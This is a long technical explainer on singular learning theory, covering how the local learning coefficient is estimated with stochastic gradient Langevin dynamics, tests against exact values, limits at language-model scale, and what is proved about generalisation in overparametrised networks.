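In practice, λ is estimated from the average excess loss instead of from volume. We draw parameter settings near a solution with probability proportional to e^(−τK), where K is the excess loss and τ is the inverse temperature. A larger τ favours lower losses. If V(ε) = c·ε^λ, the amount of volume at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The average of ε, weighted by ε^(λ−1)·e^(−τε), is then exactly λ/τ, so multiplying it by τ gives λ. For x² + y⁴, the x² term averages 1/(2τ) and the y⁴ term 1/(4τ). These add up to 3/(4τ), so λ = 3/4.

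Lau and colleagues turn this into an estimator for a trained network with parameters θ*. With n training examples and average training loss Lₙ, it is

λ̂ = nβ·(average of Lₙ(θ) over the draws − Lₙ(θ*)),

where the draws have probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ·Lₙ(θ) − (γ/2)·|θ − θ*|²).

Here nβ corresponds to τ, and β is set to 1/log n, a choice that comes from Watanabe's work on free energy. The term with γ pulls the draws back towards θ*, so that they stay around one solution instead of spreading over the whole parameter space.

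The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches with random noise added at every step. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step. The noise keeps the parameters moving around θ*, and the estimator measures how much higher the loss typically is at these points than at θ*.

Lau and colleagues conjecture that replacing the small ball in the definition with a Gaussian pull still gives the local learning coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved it.

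*How the settings affect the answer.* For a quadratic loss, the effect of γ is easy to calculate. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½·τμ/(τμ + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ when μ is far above γ/τ and close to zero when it is far below. With a million examples, τ is about 72,000, so at γ = 1 the cutoff is a curvature of about 0.000014. The estimator in effect counts the directions that are steeper than the cutoff and gives each a weight of ½.

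According to Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't have time to reach its typical loss and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. To check the step size, they borrow the acceptance probability from an older sampling method, which accepts or rejects each proposed step to correct numerical errors. They compute this probability without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

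The chain also has to run until the loss stops rising. A slow upward drift can mean the estimate is far too low. In their main experiments, they threw away the first 90% of each chain. For chains that diverge or drift to a lower loss, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10, because a much larger γ would outweigh the information in the loss.

Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent. This happens when the chain reaches a lower loss than it started with, either because θ* wasn't a minimum or because the chain has moved to a better solution.

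### Tests against known answers

Deep linear networks are the best available test. They multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation in between, so the whole network is equivalent to one matrix, but the set of weights that produce that matrix is complicated. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. Deeper linear networks tend to have lower coefficients by this formula, even though they have more parameters.

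Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's values. The largest networks had up to 40 hidden layers. The estimates followed the true values closely across the whole range, both at known solutions and at solutions found by training. Larger networks needed smaller sampling steps and more of them. The step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, while the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Some chains diverged and gave no estimate.

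Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, ran a second test on ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. They compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the full data set and includes a step to correct sampling errors. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger data sets.

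The ReLU experiment shows that small batches do little harm, but nobody knows the true coefficient of those networks, so both samplers could be wrong in the same way. In the linear experiment the true values are known, but the networks have no thresholds, so they have no dead units and no cubic directions like the one in the example above.

The linear test also has the problem that Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, while the estimator measures the local one at whichever solution it starts from. Lau and colleagues expected the difference to be small but didn't know. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers, constructs solutions at which the two coefficients are equal. It also includes more typical solutions, where they may differ, and computes their local values. Computing these values is the main obstacle to testing larger models this way.

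Exact values of the coefficient are known for only a few other families, including some mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and factor analysis. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues offer their two-parameter results as further ground truth, and note that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge. In their polynomial networks, which reuse the same weights in every layer, adding layers can lower the coefficient.

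A good measure should also give the same answer at equivalent settings of the weights. In the one-unit example, λ is ½ all along the curve wq = 1, although the curvature varies. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth and invertible change of coordinates. The sampler's estimates aren't guaranteed to, because it adds equal noise to every weight, however steep the loss is in that direction. Furman and Lau found that the estimates stayed the same under rescaling if they adjusted the step size for each weight, a technique called preconditioning.

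### Estimates for large language models

According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), the largest models to which researchers have applied the estimator or related sampling methods are Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers) with 9 billion. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used a preconditioned version of SGLD for its Pythia estimates.

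When Ji and colleagues ran the sampler on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model with standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. It was therefore no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When they made the pull toward that solution strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the loss.

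A rough calculation suggests why. In an exactly flat direction, only the pull limits the draws, and with γ = 1 they eventually spread out by about 1. That is more than 20 times the typical starting size of a weight in a layer with 1,000 inputs, which is about 0.045 under He initialisation. Raising γ narrows the spread, but it also raises the cutoff γ/τ below which curvature doesn't count towards the estimate.

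Ji and colleagues therefore kept the draws inside a region where the predictions hardly changed. They varied one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time and measured the loss on a bracket-matching task. Inside that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At a fairly high inverse temperature, the fourth-order correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate. At this scale the estimator did little more than count directions by their curvature, which one can also do with the Fisher matrix.

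The count also didn't converge. Raising the inverse temperature a hundredfold, from an already high value, multiplied the count by roughly 15. It would have stayed constant if the volume had followed a single power law over that range. The Fisher matrix had no gap between its large and small eigenvalues, so lowering the cutoff kept adding directions. Hessian rank has the same weakness in such a model, since it depends on which eigenvalues one treats as zero.

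This evidence comes from one model and one artificial task. Comparisons between estimates can still be useful if the settings are the same. Lau and colleagues treated their values for ResNet18, an image classifier, as relative because they had no true value to calibrate them against. But an estimate of 500 for a language model wouldn't be evidence that exactly 1,000 parameters matter.

### What the number depends on

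**The solution.** The coefficient belongs to a parameter setting, not to the function it computes. All four arrangements of the spare unit compute ReLU(x), with exponents from 3/2 to 2. A low coefficient doesn't mean that the function is simple in any wider sense either. Lau and colleagues make the point with a one-parameter model,

f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the loss for the target f₁ is quadratic, so its coefficient is ½. Near w = 0 the loss for the target f₂ grows as w¹⁶, so its coefficient is only 1/16, even though the lookup table takes far longer to describe. They think that such a mismatch is less likely in real networks, whose parameters don't merely blend two ready-made functions.

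Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves λ unchanged, but taking the square root of the loss doubles λ, so values based on root mean squared error aren't comparable with values based on squared error. The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues is stricter than the training loss, so its λ is at least as high.

The coefficient λ depends on the input data as well as the weights. Suppose the spare unit in the example has its fold at 1.5 and an outgoing weight of zero. If the inputs run from −1 to 1, the unit is dead and λ = 3/2. If they run from −2 to 2, it is live and λ = 2, even though the weights are the same. Wang and Murfet use this dependence to choose training data that raise the coefficient of a solution they want to avoid.

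The exponent is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, but a trained network and a finite data set involve only a limited range of losses. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a chosen ε, as the slope of log V against log ε. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. If c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. The exponent is about ¼ for losses well above that, where the quartic term dominates, and ½ for losses well below it. They call twice the exponent of the behavioural loss the "effective parameter count", and say that how to choose ε is still an open problem.

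A small difference in λ may also have little effect on the volumes until ε is very small. The duplicate and the zero-weight unit have exponents 11/6 and 2, which differ by 1/6, so ε has to become a million times smaller for the ratio between their volumes to change by a factor of ten. At any realistic loss, the constants in front of the powers could matter more than the difference in exponents.

The definition of degeneracy assumes that the solution is a minimum. At a saddle such as x² − y² it fails, because the region where the loss is less than ε above the saddle's includes everything downhill and doesn't shrink to nothing as ε does. Levine suggests measuring the points whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, but leaves open whether this is the right replacement. The sampling estimator still returns a number at a saddle or wherever else training stops. Large language models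 are rarely trained to a minimum, so the estimator is usually applied to them at points that aren't minima.

One way around this problem is to use the trained network's own outputs as the target. The behavioural loss does this, so the current parameters fit perfectly and are always a global minimum. Ji and colleagues similarly use the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the trained model's predictions. The coefficient then describes how many ways there are to preserve the network's current behaviour, including its mistakes.

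## What has been proved about generalisation in networks larger than needed?

Extra units don't necessarily make a network generalise worse. If the network predicts by averaging over a Bayesian posterior, its expected error on new data is about λ/n after n examples, where λ is the learning coefficient from the previous section. For deep ReLU networks on bounded inputs, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the network that generated the data, however much larger the trained network is. These results hold for large n, and the constants they leave out can be large.

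### From volume to prediction error

Suppose a true distribution generates n examples. A Bayesian model assigns them the probability Zₙ, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and its free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. Predicting with the true distribution would give an average loss of S per example, where S is the entropy of the outputs given the inputs. The expected free energy is nS plus the extra loss that comes from not knowing the parameters.

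With K(θ) as the expected excess loss, this cost has a simple upper bound:

E[Fₙ] ≤ nS − log(prior average of e^(−nK(θ))).

The exponential is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and close to zero where K is far above it. Its average is therefore roughly the volume of settings with K below 1/n, which shrinks like n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this volume is λ·log n. When the log-likelihood is analytic, Watanabe's theory shows that the bound is tight to this order:

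E[Fₙ] = nS + λ·log n + smaller terms.

In a regular model, the second term is the BIC penalty.

The free energy also determines how well the model predicts. After n examples, the probability it gives to the next output is Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, so its expected loss on that output is E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ]. Subtracting S leaves the expected generalisation error Gₙ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the averaged prediction:

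E[Gₙ] = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] − S ≈ λ·(log(n + 1) − log n) ≈ λ/n.

A coefficient of 3/2, as in the two-unit network of the previous section, corresponds to an error of about 0.0015 after 1,000 examples. A regular model that also had seven parameters would have an error of 0.0035.

The formula λ/n rests on several assumptions. Some parameter setting must reproduce the true distribution exactly, since otherwise part of the error never goes away. The number of examples must grow while the network stays the same size, so the formula gives little information about a network with more parameters than examples. The prediction must average over the posterior, whereas ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights (the next section covers how much this matters). The standard proof also requires an analytic log-likelihood, which rules out ReLU.

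### Deep ReLU networks with spare units and layers

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, avoid the last restriction by estimating the volume directly. In their theorem, a ReLU network generates the data, with Gaussian noise on its outputs, and the model is a ReLU network that may be wider and deeper. Each of its layers must be at least as wide as the corresponding layer of the true network, and any extra layers at least as wide as the true network's last hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, then

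E[Fₙ] ≤ nS + (d*/2)·log n + C,

where d* is the number of weights and biases in the true network. The coefficient of log n does not depend on the size of the model.

The proof uses a set of parameter settings that all compute nearly the right function. In these settings, one part of the model copies the true network, with each of its d* parameters within about 1/√n of the correct value. Every spare unit in a later layer has negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it always outputs zero and its parameters can vary over ranges that do not shrink as n grows.

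Extra layers need different treatment, because a layer of dead units would block the signal. In each extra layer, enough units have positive biases and nearly copy the previous layer, so they are always on and act linearly. The output layer then undoes their combined effect.

Throughout this set, the output differs from the true function by at most a constant times (|x| + 1)/√n. The excess loss K is therefore at most a constant divided by n, so e^(−nK) is at least a fixed positive constant. The volume of the set is proportional to (1/√n)^d*, so its negative logarithm is (d*/2)·log n plus a constant.

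In the two-unit example, the true network has one hidden unit and four parameters, so the theorem gives a bound of 2 on the coefficient, whose exact value is 3/2. The proof ignores rescaling. Accounting for it would lower the bound by ½ for each hidden unit of the true network.

If the inputs can be arbitrarily large in either direction, a first-layer unit with non-zero incoming weights cannot be off for every input. The weights from spare first-layer units to the needed units in the next layer must therefore shrink like 1/√n as well. With H₂ first-layer units in the model, H₂* in the true network and H₃* units in the true network's next layer, this adds H₃*(H₂ − H₂*)/2 to the coefficient. The bound still does not depend on the model's depth or the width of its later layers. Nagayasu and Watanabe say their general bound equals half the parameter count of the true network, but this holds only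 for the version with bounded or non-negative inputs.

### What the constant hides

Suppose the digit classifier has Gaussian noise on its ten outputs and ten hidden units are enough to compute the true function. The true network has 7,960 parameters, and the theorem gives a coefficient of 3,980. A model with 100 hidden units has 79,510 parameters, and one with 1,000 has 795,010. At 60,000 examples, λ/n is at most 0.07 for both models, whereas regular models of these sizes would have errors of about 0.66 and 6.6.

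But the constant C depends on the size of the model. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the chance that a hidden unit's 784 incoming weights and its bias are all negative is 2⁻⁷⁸⁵. Switching off one spare unit in this way adds 785·log 2, or about 544, to the bound on the free energy. Ninety spare units add about 49,000, more than the 44,000 that comes from the log n term at 60,000 examples. Other ways of switching units off, such as a very negative bias, may add much less. The theorem doesn't limit how fast C grows with the model.

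A bound on the free energy does not necessarily bound its increase from one example to the next. Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore assume, without proof, that the error has an asymptotic expansion, and conclude that it is then at most λ/n. Even without this assumption, the expected errors at sample sizes from 0 to n − 1 sum to E[Fₙ] − nS, so their average is at most ((d*/2)·log n + C)/n.

The same inequality holds when the true function isn't exactly a ReLU network, as long as the model can approximate it with an excess loss much smaller than 1/n. This condition is demanding because the approximation has to improve as the data set grows.

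### A linear network

The theorem gives only an upper bound for ReLU networks, but exact coefficients are known for linear networks. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) restates her formula for linear networks of any depth and extends it to networks with biases.

A linear network with layers of 10, 10 and 10 units and no biases has 200 weights in two matrices, W₁ and W₂, and computes the product W₂W₁. With no redundancy, λ would be half the parameter count, or 100. The symmetry of linear layers described earlier gives 100 redundant directions, so λ would be 50 if that were the only source of redundancy. When the true product has rank 2, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 42.

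The additional reduction comes from the eight dimensions that the true function does not use. Matching the rank-2 part imposes 36 conditions on the weights. On the other eight dimensions, the product must be zero. If W₁ preserves all eight, W₂ must send each of them to zero, which adds 8 × 8 = 64 conditions, for a total of 100.

The two matrices can also share this task. W₁ can map the eight dimensions onto only four, which takes 16 conditions. W₂ then has to send only those four to zero, which takes 8 × 4 = 32. The total is now 36 + 16 + 32 = 84, half of which is 42.

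Deeper networks can divide the task in more ways. The table gives the results of Aoyagi's formula for networks with ten units in every layer when the true map has rank 2.

| Weight matrices | Weights | Half the weights | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 42 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 800 | 400 | 36 |

λ stays at 36 after eight matrices. Adding biases to every layer raises λ by 5 at any depth, because the only change to the function is ten new constants added to its outputs. All these networks compute the same set of functions, so a deeper one has a lower Bayesian error for large n despite having more parameters.

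### A tanh network that learns nothing

The reduction can be much greater in a nonlinear network. Let

f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₀₀·tanh(b₁₀₀x),

and let the true function be zero, so that the outputs are pure noise and every unit is spare. The network has 200 parameters, and half of this is 100. Setting all the outgoing weights to zero while leaving the incoming ones free would give 50. The exact coefficient is 5, by a formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005 and that Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes.

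The 5 comes from a short calculation. The Taylor series of tanh has only odd powers, so f is a sum of terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on. The coefficient of xᵏ is proportional to a₁b₁ᵏ + … + a₁₀₀b₁₀₀ᵏ. The loss is below ε only if each coefficient is at most about √ε.

Now suppose every incoming weight is at most about ε^(1/40) in size. This multiplies the volume by ε^(100/40), which adds 2.5 to the exponent. The coefficient of xᵏ is then at most about ε^(k/40), but it needs to be as small as ε^(20/40). The exponent falls short by 19/40 for x, 17/40 for x³, and so on down to 1/40 for x¹⁹. These ten shortfalls add up to another 2.5. From x²¹ onwards the coefficients are already small enough, so the total is 5.

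The coefficient λ grows slowly with the number of units. For a wide network it is about half the square root of that number, so a network with 10,000 units has λ = 50, although it has 20,000 parameters.

### How much spare units cost with smooth activations

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to other analytic activations and to several inputs and outputs, for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Kurumadani compares the resulting formula to shopping on a budget. The budget is the number of incoming weights of the spare units, and each Taylor coefficient of the output uses an amount equal to its degree. Coefficients are counted from the lowest degree up, with a fraction for the last if the budget covers only part of it, and the count cannot exceed the number of outgoing weights of the spare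 units. Half the count is an upper bound on what the spare units add to λ.

The tanh network has a budget of 100, which covers exactly ten items because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so the bound is again 5. SiLU has terms of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which gives a bound of about 5.2 for the same network. If the true function is not zero, each unit needed to represent it adds half of that unit's parameter count to the bound, much as in the ReLU theorem.

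Spare tanh units increase λ even on bounded inputs, while spare ReLU units can be dead and add nothing to it. The lack of biases also matters, because a SiLU unit with a very negative bias would be nearly off.

Spare units can also copy a unit that the true network needs. With one input and one output, a single tanh copy adds at most ¼ to λ, compared with ½ for a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Copying gives the smaller upper bound on λ for up to nine spare units, or 17 for SiLU, and setting the spare weights to zero gives the smaller one beyond that.

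These bounds match the known exact values for tanh networks with one input, but they can be too high with more inputs. For the 10-10-10 linear network above, Kurumadani's formula gives 50, the value from symmetry alone, but the exact value is 42.

### Does it help to learn the first layer?

Watanabe uses these ideas to compare two ways of training a wide tanh network with one hidden layer. The first draws the first-layer weights at random, keeps them fixed and learns only the outgoing weights, while the second learns both layers. The true function is again zero, and there are far more examples than hidden units.

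With fixed first-layer weights, the model is linear in its remaining parameters and regular. With H hidden units and N outputs, its error is therefore HN/(2n). Learning the first layer as well adds parameters but makes the model singular, which can lower the error. (The paper's abstract attributes the singularities to the model with fixed weights, but its argument shows the opposite.)

Watanabe's main example has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. With fixed first-layer weights, the error is about 500,000/n. With both layers learned, he gives an upper bound of about 13,737/n, even though the number of learned parameters doubles to two million.

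The second figure is doubtful because it comes from a simplified formula for very wide networks, and 10,000 units are too few for that simplification when there are 100 inputs. A function of 100 variables has 171,700 different cubic terms, far more than the network has units. The more exact bound from which Watanabe derives the formula gives about 170,000/n at these sizes.

Kurumadani's rule gives the same number. It starts from one million, the number of incoming weights, and subtracts 1 for each linear coefficient and 3 for each cubic one. Subtracting for all 10,000 linear coefficients leaves 990,000, which is enough for 330,000 cubic ones. The total is 340,000 coefficients, so the learning coefficient is at most 170,000. In this example, learning both layers therefore still lowers the error by a factor of at least about three, but the paper does not establish the factor of 36 that its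 figures imply.

With one output and many inputs, Watanabe's bound is about 1.36·H/n. This is higher than the H/(2n) for fixed first-layer weights, so the bound shows no gain from learning the first layer. However, setting all the outgoing weights to zero shows that λ is never above HN/2, so learning the first layer does not make things worse.

In Watanabe's derivation, a direction in the space of outgoing weights contributes fully to the error only when n times its Fisher eigenvalue is far above 1. With one input and 100 units, the functions tanh(bx) are so similar that many eigenvalues are tiny. The predicted error of 50/n for fixed weights would therefore apply only to enormous data sets, and the error on data sets of ordinary size would be smaller.

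Watanabe also proves a comparison that doesn't require a zero target or a large n. If both methods use the same prior, the expected free energy when both layers are learned is at most its average when the first-layer weights are drawn at random and fixed. This follows directly because minus the logarithm of an average is at most the average of minus the logarithms. The free energy adds up the errors at successive sample sizes, so learning both layers gives a total expected error at least as low, although the error at a particular n could still be higher.

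### Other results for ReLU networks and single solutions

Aoyagi also gives a formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It removes the dead units, divides the others into groups and adds up the groups' linear-network coefficients. In the two-unit example from the previous section, the formula agrees with the direct calculation, after adding ½ for the output constant, when the spare unit is dead or has a zero outgoing weight. When the spare unit is a duplicate, the formula gives 3/2 if the two units form one group and 5/2 if they form two, but the direct calculation gave 11/6. The formula appears to leave out the error that arises between two thresholds as they move apart.

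For networks that end in a softmax, Aoyagi shows that only the differences between the outputs affect λ. Ten outputs therefore count as nine.

All the error formulas so far concern predictions averaged over a posterior. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove a bound that applies to a single trained network, whatever method produced it, if its parameters lie within some distance δ of a setting θ₀ with the lowest possible expected loss. With high probability, its expected loss exceeds its training loss by at most

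96·√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η.

Here λ is the local learning coefficient at θ₀, B is an upper limit on the loss, L and C are constants, and a smaller margin η makes the guarantee less certain.

This bound is much weaker than λ/n. Its first term shrinks only as 1/√n, and the term Cδ² does not shrink as n grows. If λ = 5 and L and B are both 1, the first term is about 1.24 at 60,000 examples, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. It falls to 0.1 only at about nine million examples.

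The proof also makes little use of singularity beyond flat directions. It first derives a bound from the rank of the Hessian and then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large, so keeping the rank would give a bound at least as tight. The theorem requires an analytic loss, and Muta and Imaizumi report that their experiments with ReLU networks do not clearly support the claim that the rank is at most 2λ.

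### When a singular point brings no reduction

A singularity does not always lower λ beyond what symmetry already explains. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studies this in networks whose activation functions are powers. The set of functions a network can compute may cross itself, and one might expect λ to be lower when the true function lies on a crossing.

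Graziani proves that λ often has the same value at a singular point as at a typical point, where it is d/2. Here d is the number of parameters minus the number of symmetry directions. The result holds if the function can change in d independent ways at every real parameter setting that computes the true function. In one example with d = 8, three separate families of parameter settings compute the function at the singular point, and λ is still 4. Near any one parameter setting, the network produces only one of the branches that meet at the singular point, so the crossing does not affect the volume.

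λ does fall if the number of independent ways to change the function drops from d to some smaller number r. It is then at most (d + r)/4. This can happen even where the set of functions has no singular points. The network f(x) = b·(ax)³ can compute every multiple of x³, so its functions form a straight line. If the true function is a non-zero multiple of x³, λ is ½. If it is zero, λ is only 1/6, because the function barely changes when a moves away from zero.

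Graziani shows that for some of these architectures, including all those with a high enough power, λ can fall below d/2 only if the true function is, or is a limit of, functions that a network with inactive or redundant units can compute. In these networks, any reduction in λ beyond what symmetry causes therefore depends on part of the network being unnecessary for the target.

The same dependence limits the ReLU theorem's guarantee. Suppose the true function needs all 100 hidden units of the digit classifier, and rescaling is the only continuous way to change the weights without changing the function. Then λ is only 50 less than half the parameter count, and λ/n is practically the same as for a regular model of that size.

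## Do trained networks generalise because of degeneracy?

Degeneracy cannot change how well a given function performs on new data. It can only affect which function training finds. Muta and Imaizumi describe three weight settings of a small linear network that all compute the same function, and so make the same errors, although their local learning coefficients are 7, 10.5 and 7. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to show how degeneracy affects the choice of function. The usual one has three premises:

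- Simple functions take up more of parameter space than complicated ones.
- Training ends at a function with a probability roughly proportional to its volume.
- On natural data, simple functions generalise.

### Why redundancy favours simple functions

In the two-unit network used earlier to compare spare units, a function with one fold can leave the other unit dead. The parameter settings within an excess loss ε of that function have a volume proportional to ε^(3/2). A function with two folds needs both units, so its only free directions are the two rescalings, and its volume is proportional to ε^(5/2). At ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, a one-fold function has about 10,000 times the volume of a two-fold function.

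But there are far more two-fold functions. At that tolerance, about ε^(−5/2) of them are distinguishable, compared with ε^(−3/2) one-fold functions. The number of functions times the volume of each is of order one for both kinds, so randomly drawn weights are not especially likely to give a simple function. Simple functions gain an advantage only when training data rule out most of the complicated ones.

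A short calculation shows how this works. Let p be the share of parameter space whose settings compute the true function, and call a setting bad if it gives the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. A bad setting fits n independent, correctly labelled examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Averaged over training sets, the bad settings that fit therefore occupy at most e^(−εn) of parameter space. The correct settings always fit, and they occupy p. If we pick a setting at random from all those that fit, the chance that it is bad is at most

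e^(−εn)/p.

This becomes small once n is well above log(1/p)/ε, so the error rate is roughly log(1/p)/n or less. Redundancy helps by making p larger.

Suppose that ten hidden units are enough for the digit classifier, that the labels contain no noise, and that each parameter takes one of 16 values, including zero. A setting computes the true function if ten units have the right 7,960 parameters and the other 90 have zero outgoing weights, which fixes another 900 parameters. The remaining 70,650 are free. So log(1/p) is at most 8,860·log 16, or about 24,600, and with 60,000 training images the error rate is at most about 41%. If all 79,510 parameters had to be right, the bound would be 367%, which is too high to guarantee anything. Widening the network to 1,000 hidden units raises the bound from 41% to 83%, because every spare unit still needs ten zero weights.

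Buzaglo and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2024 for networks whose weights come from a finite set of values. It does not carry over directly to ordinary weights, since a continuous weight is exactly zero with probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend it to deep ReLU networks with weights spread uniformly between −M and M. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d approximates the true function to within τ/2. The large network has width W and depth D, and they pick its weights at random from all the settings that match every training label to within τ. With high probability, its predictions on new inputs are off by more than τ at most a fraction of about

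wdWD/n

of the time, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The factor wWD is roughly the number of constrained weights. Each needed unit has to ignore the spare units in the layer before it, which constrains about W of its incoming weights, and each of the D layers has w needed units. The weights between spare units, which are the great majority in a wide network, stay free. The extra factor d appears because small errors in the weights can grow exponentially as they pass through the layers, so a deep network needs more precise weights. Madhow and Wang show that some deep networks are stable enough not to need most of this extra precision.

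The bound is too loose for networks of ordinary size. For a network with 784 inputs, ten outputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, it is more than 260,000 examples times the unspecified constant, but the network has only 99,700 parameters. This assumes that ten units per layer are enough, that inputs and weights lie between −1 and 1, and that τ is 0.01. The bound is smaller relative to the number of parameters in wider networks, because it grows in proportion to W while the number of parameters grows with W².

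Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the labels. Their proof adds a narrow spike to the small network for each wrong label, which shows that a fairly small network can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. If a fraction α of the labels is wrong, the error rate is about Wα, again ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. At width 100, the guarantee is lost once 1% of the labels are wrong.

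### Drawing weights at random until they fit

Researchers can run the random learner in these theorems as an experiment if the training set is tiny. They draw all the weights at random, check whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and repeat until it does. Random guessing would fit 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion, which limits the method to a few dozen examples.

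In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this method, which they call "guess and check", to argue that networks can generalise without gradient descent. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, on between 2 and 32 images from two classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The network can fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but random draws rarely found such bad solutions. Chiang and colleagues report that the randomly drawn networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

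In that last comparison, Chiang and colleagues compared networks only with others that had a similar training loss after normalising the weights. They note that without this grouping SGD does much better, because most of the random solutions have higher losses. They also tried larger training sets, using methods that search step by step without gradients. The networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But such searches do not draw solutions in proportion to volume, and Chiang and colleagues say that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

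Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and attributed much of the apparent tie between SGD and random sampling to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD to fit the same 16 images of zeros and sevens, and randomly drew another 2,000 that also fitted them. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random draws. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random draws did about as well as before.

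The scale of the starting weights matters for SGD because large weights give large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, so training practically stops, leaving some examples very close to the boundary between the classes. The scale does not affect random draws, because these networks have no biases, so multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive number does not change the chosen class.

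Peleg and Hein also separated the effects of width and depth. Widening the network improved the results of SGD but hardly affected random draws, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Deepening the network worsened the results of both by similar amounts, which suggests that the architecture was the cause. Chiang and colleagues had reported that wider networks did better. Peleg and Hein object that that study's method of normalising the loss is unsuitable for comparing widths, because it divides by a matrix norm that depends on the matrix's size. For example, the k × k identity matrix has a norm of √k by this measure, though it never makes a vector longer.

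These results don't settle how width and depth affect random solutions in general. In matrix factorisation, which theorists often study as a stand-in for neural networks, random solutions that fit the data provably generalise worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

An accuracy of 82.8% from 16 images is far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the architecture has a useful bias. But SGD with good starting weights had an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 17.2% for the random draws, so volume alone cannot explain most of its success on this task. The random draws only had to classify the training images correctly, by any margin, so a Bayesian posterior based on the usual loss, which would give more weight to networks that classify them confidently, might do better than 82.8%.

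The calculation with p also doesn't explain the 82.8% accuracy. After 16 examples, it could guarantee an error rate of 17.2% only if at least one random network in 16 classified every image correctly. Guess and check would then need at most about 16 draws on average, however large the training set. But Peleg and Hein report that the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of examples, so perfect networks must be much rarer than one in 16. Random solutions therefore generalise better on this task than the theorem can guarantee.

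### Does gradient descent choose functions by volume?

Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like a Bayesian sampler. They estimated how often SGD ended at each function that fits the training data, and found that this frequency correlated strongly with the function's probability under a Bayesian posterior. But Peleg and Hein point out that the estimate of the posterior relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A correlation across many orders of magnitude can also hide large differences between functions with similar probabilities, and those differences may determine the test accuracy.

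The comparison has some theoretical support. SGD with a constant step size can behave approximately like Langevin sampling, which is used to estimate the learning coefficient. But Langevin sampling adds the same amount of noise everywhere, whereas the noise in SGD comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. With squared error, a network that fits every example exactly has zero gradient for each one, so the noise disappears and the parameters stop moving, even if a region with far more volume is nearby. Wang and Murfet therefore treat the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis with some evidence behind it.

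Comparisons of many optimisers give weaker but broader evidence. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training VGG13, a convolutional network, with 11 gradient-based and two gradient-free methods. All generalised far better than a linear model, though there were differences between them. This suggests that the shape of the loss matters more than any one optimiser. Other experiments have found that quasi-Newton methods, which use curvature estimates to choose their steps, can reach deeper minima than SGD but generalise worse.

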